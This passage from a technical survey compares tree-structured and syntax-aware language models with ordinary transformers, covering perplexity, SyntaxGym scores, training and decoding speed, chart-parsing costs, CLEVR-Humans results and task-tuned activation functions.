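The full mask was worse than ordinary attention in every column. Masking only half of the attention heads gave the lowest perplexity of any model, both at this size and at 100 million weights. A partial restriction can therefore improve prediction slightly, although it did not help with summaries.

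Pushdown Layers slightly improved perplexity in the original experiments, but not in Wang and colleagues' own version, which had 100 million weights. There, the layers raised the syntactic score from 69.8 to 74.9 but also raised perplexity from 15.4 to 19.3. The perplexity is again an upper bound, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested no masked models at this size. They compared trees under ordinary attention with a control that adds *pause tokens*, dummy symbols that the model reads after each token of text. Pause tokens contain no information about the sentence, but each gives the network an extra position at which to compute. On eleven general tests, including grade-school science and common-sense reasoning, the words-only model averaged 53.2%, the best tree model 55.9%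 and the model with two pause tokens after each token 55.8%. Most of the benefit of trees on general tasks may therefore come from the additional computation.

The tree model kept a small lead on grammar, with a syntactic score of 89.0 compared with 88.0 for words only and 86.6 for the pause tokens. The advantage of trees over plain text on SyntaxGym was about 10 points at 100 million weights, zero at 500 million and 1 point at 1 billion. The training texts differed, so this trend does not isolate the effect of size. But it weakens an argument from 2022, when Sartran and colleagues pointed out that Transformer Grammars beat GPT-2, Gopher and Chinchilla. Those three models scored between 78 and 80, although Gopher has 280 billion weights. Plain models now score well above that with far fewer weights than Gopher, even allowing for slight differences in how the two studies average the tests.

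### Longer sequences and slower attention

Trees slow a model down even without a mask, because it has to process the brackets. On the BBC text, adding labelled opening and closing brackets increased the number of training tokens from 0.80 billion to 1.96 billion. Transformer Grammars processes each closing bracket twice, which raises the count to 2.54 billion.

Models with a mask that changes with every sentence also can't run on the highly optimised code written for ordinary attention, and need slower, more general code. In an earlier set of runs by Wang and colleagues, models with 100 million weights trained at 62,175 tokens per second with ordinary attention and 37,975 with structural masks. Using different masks for different heads reduced the speed to 3,375 tokens per second, about 18 times slower than ordinary attention. The researchers later wrote special code for the masked models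 but did not repeat the measurements, so the gaps may now be smaller.

The slowdown is greater when a model writes text. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, the words-only model took 5.6 milliseconds per token. The tree models took from 26 milliseconds, for a design with binary trees and visible words, to 84 milliseconds, for the design closest to Transformer Grammars. The brackets and the mask explain only part of the slowdown, because the tree models also kept two candidate texts at a time while the words-only model kept one.

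### The size of a chart

Models that infer their own trees pay a different price. Grounded Latent Trees fills a chart in which every span of two or more words gets a cell, and every cell considers all its split points. A sentence of n words has n − l + 1 spans of length l, each with l − 1 split points, so the number of combinations is

Σ (n − l + 1)(l − 1), for l from 2 to n, which equals (n³ − n)/6

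For 2 + 3 × 4, which has five symbols, this gives 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20 combinations. The longest questions in CLEVR and CLOSURE have 43 words and punctuation marks, which gives 13,244 combinations. To reduce this number, Bogin and colleagues deleted words such as "the" and "of", which shortened the longest questions to 25 words and left 2,600 combinations.

The number of combinations also explains why the model averages the sets of objects over the split points before it runs the Visual module. This module compares the objects in the image and takes a lot of computation. For a 43-word question, averaging first means the module runs once per span, 903 times in total, instead of once per split point, 13,244 times. Bogin and colleagues say that averaging first made training feasible.

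For a passage of 1,024 tokens, a typical training length for a small language model, a full chart needs about 179 million combinations. A layer of ordinary attention compares about 1 million pairs. A model also has to compute the chart's cells in order of span length, because the vector for a ten-word span depends on the vectors of shorter spans. Even a processor that could work on any number of cells at once would need 42 rounds for a 43-word question, while a 12-layer transformer needs 12 rounds at any length.

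### Making charts cheap enough for language modelling

The model in *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) fills only part of the chart. A small parser scores each gap between words and builds a provisional tree by cutting the sentence at the highest-scoring gaps first. The model then follows the cuts in reverse to decide which neighbours to merge first. In a six-word sentence, it might start by merging words 1 and 2 and, at the same time, words 5 and 6. After that it skips every cell that would separate one of these pairs, such as the cell for words 2 and 3. Some remaining spans can still be split in more than one place. For example, words 1 to 4 can divide after the second or third word, and the model averages over the two options in the same way as Grounded Latent Trees.

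With this pruning, computation grows in proportion to n instead of n³. The number of rounds is roughly the height of the provisional tree. For 32 words, a balanced tree needs about 5 rounds, while a full chart needs 31. Very lopsided trees would lose this advantage, so training penalises trees more than 15 levels high. The model also divides long texts into sentences and builds a separate chart for each. If the small parser makes a mistake, pruning can remove the correct phrase from consideration.

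Older models of this kind were also slow to train, because they generated a sentence from left to right and each new phrase vector depended on the ones before it, so the steps could not run in parallel. Hu and colleagues first compute all the phrase vectors with the chart, then feed them to a transformer together with the words. A left-to-right model normally cannot receive vectors computed from the whole sentence, because they would reveal the words it is supposed to predict. Under restricted access, a phrase vector contains nothing from outside its phrase, so the model can receive it as soon as the phrase is complete, which allows faster, parallel training.

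The transformer predicts either the next word or an instruction to join the last two phrases. Three layers choose between the two, and 9 or 21 further layers predict the words, so the extra joining steps use only a small part of the network. Like the models with visible words in the sixteen-design comparison, the transformer can use the phrase vectors and everything it has computed for earlier words, including those in finished phrases.

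Hu and colleagues also avoided the need for a supplied parser. The chart learns its trees through the task of guessing each word from the text on both sides of it. When next-word prediction also shaped the trees, they became biased towards branching to the left, probably because left-branching trees give the model more context at each step, whether or not they match the grammar. Hu and colleagues therefore stopped next-word prediction from adjusting the choice of splits.

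Hu and colleagues trained the models at the sizes of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on a web collection of about 9 billion tokens, and trained versions of GPT-2 on the same text for comparison. The medium model did better on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, averaging 79.0% against 77.2% for a GPT-2 with about the same number of weights. On SyntaxGym the medium model scored 87.2 and GPT-2 medium 83.0, but the small model scored 82.6, slightly below GPT-2 small at 83.3. Hu and colleagues note that SyntaxGym scores vary considerably because the test is small, and GPT-2 medium scored below GPT-2 small. The models and their GPT-2 counterparts wrote about equally good summaries.

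In a speed test on texts of 1,024 tokens, an older model that also learns its own trees took 63 times as long as the new model to train on the same amount of text. The new model still takes 1.5 to 5 times as long to train as a plain GPT. Nearly all the extra time goes to the composition network, which has only a tenth of the weights. Part of this is due to inefficient use of memory, which better software could reduce. Olmo Hybrid, which adds recurrent layers without restricting the model, reached a given score with fewer training tokens than a transformer. A hierarchical model that takes several times as long to train has to offer a larger benefit to be worthwhile, and the gains over GPT-2 are modest.

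### Questions written by people

A restricted network may also suit only the kind of task its designers had in mind. Bogin and colleagues tested this on CLEVR-Humans, a set of 32,164 questions that people wrote about CLEVR's images. The questions contain new words and new kinds of reasoning. All the models trained first on CLEVR's artificial questions and then on some of the human ones.

| Model | Human questions | CLOSURE |
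|---|---|---|
| MAC | 81.5% | 72.4% |
| Grounded Latent Trees | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| FiLM | 75.9% | 60.1% |
| NS-VQA | 67.0% | 77.2% |

MAC trailed Grounded Latent Trees by 24 points on CLOSURE, which tests new combinations, but led by 5 on questions written by people. NS-VQA, which translates each question into a program and runs it by fixed rules, did worst on the human questions. A fixed list of operations helps when it covers every question, but people's questions often need other operations.

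Letting each word's representation depend on the whole question had no measurable effect on this test, so the restricted view probably did not cause Grounded Latent Trees' 5-point deficit. The limited set of modules is a more likely cause, since a phrase can refer only to a set of objects. Some errors had simpler causes. In the sample that Bogin and colleagues examined, the model correctly answered only one of five questions with spelling mistakes and three of eight with unfamiliar relations such as "near". These samples are small, and without the same analysis of MAC we cannot tell which kinds of question account for the gap.

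### Tuning a network to one task

The restrictions on Grounded Latent Trees are an extreme case of fitting a network to a task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, measured how well much smaller changes to a network carry over from one task to another. Their experiments offer evidence on whether a bias that helps with one kind of problem hurts on others, but they do not test restricted access, because the modified networks can attend to as much of the input as before.

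Between attention steps, a transformer passes each number in its vectors through a fixed curve, usually GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Teney and colleagues replaced this curve with an adjustable one made of straight segments, and did something similar for the softmax in attention. For each task, they trained several networks at once from different starting points, with the adjustable curves shared between them. They fitted the curves to examples held back from the networks' ordinary training, so that the curves would not simply fit one set of weights. They then froze the curves and trained new networks with them from scratch, on the same task or a different one.

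The experiments used eight small algorithmic tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence, deciding whether brackets match, and a nested arithmetic task called Mano. A Mano problem such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3, evaluated modulo 7, must be worked out from the inside, like the expressions that suit a tree network. Networks with tuned curves learned addition and Mano two to three times faster. On Mano, standard transformers fitted their training data but made errors on new expressions, a problem that tuning the curves solved. A better bias for a hierarchical task therefore does not always require hiding part of the input.

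Teney and colleagues found that designs tuned for one algorithmic task rarely helped when trained on another, and often did worse than a standard transformer. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order.

On ordinary text and code, the tuned curves improved results by much less, but the improvements carried over better from one dataset to another. On simple children's stories, accuracy at predicting the next token rose for 11 of 12 network sizes, usually by less than one percentage point. Gains were larger for code than for natural language, and the researchers suggest this may be because code is more systematically structured. When they started from a softmax and let training adjust it, it hardly changed, so softmax may already be close to the best choice of its kind for language.

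These results favour general-purpose networks for handling many tasks with one model, and specialised networks for a single narrow problem. However, Teney and colleagues tuned each design to only one task at a time, so tuning on several tasks together might still produce a network that does well on both language and algorithms. Their networks were also far smaller than current language models, and they acknowledge that differences between architectures may disappear with more data.
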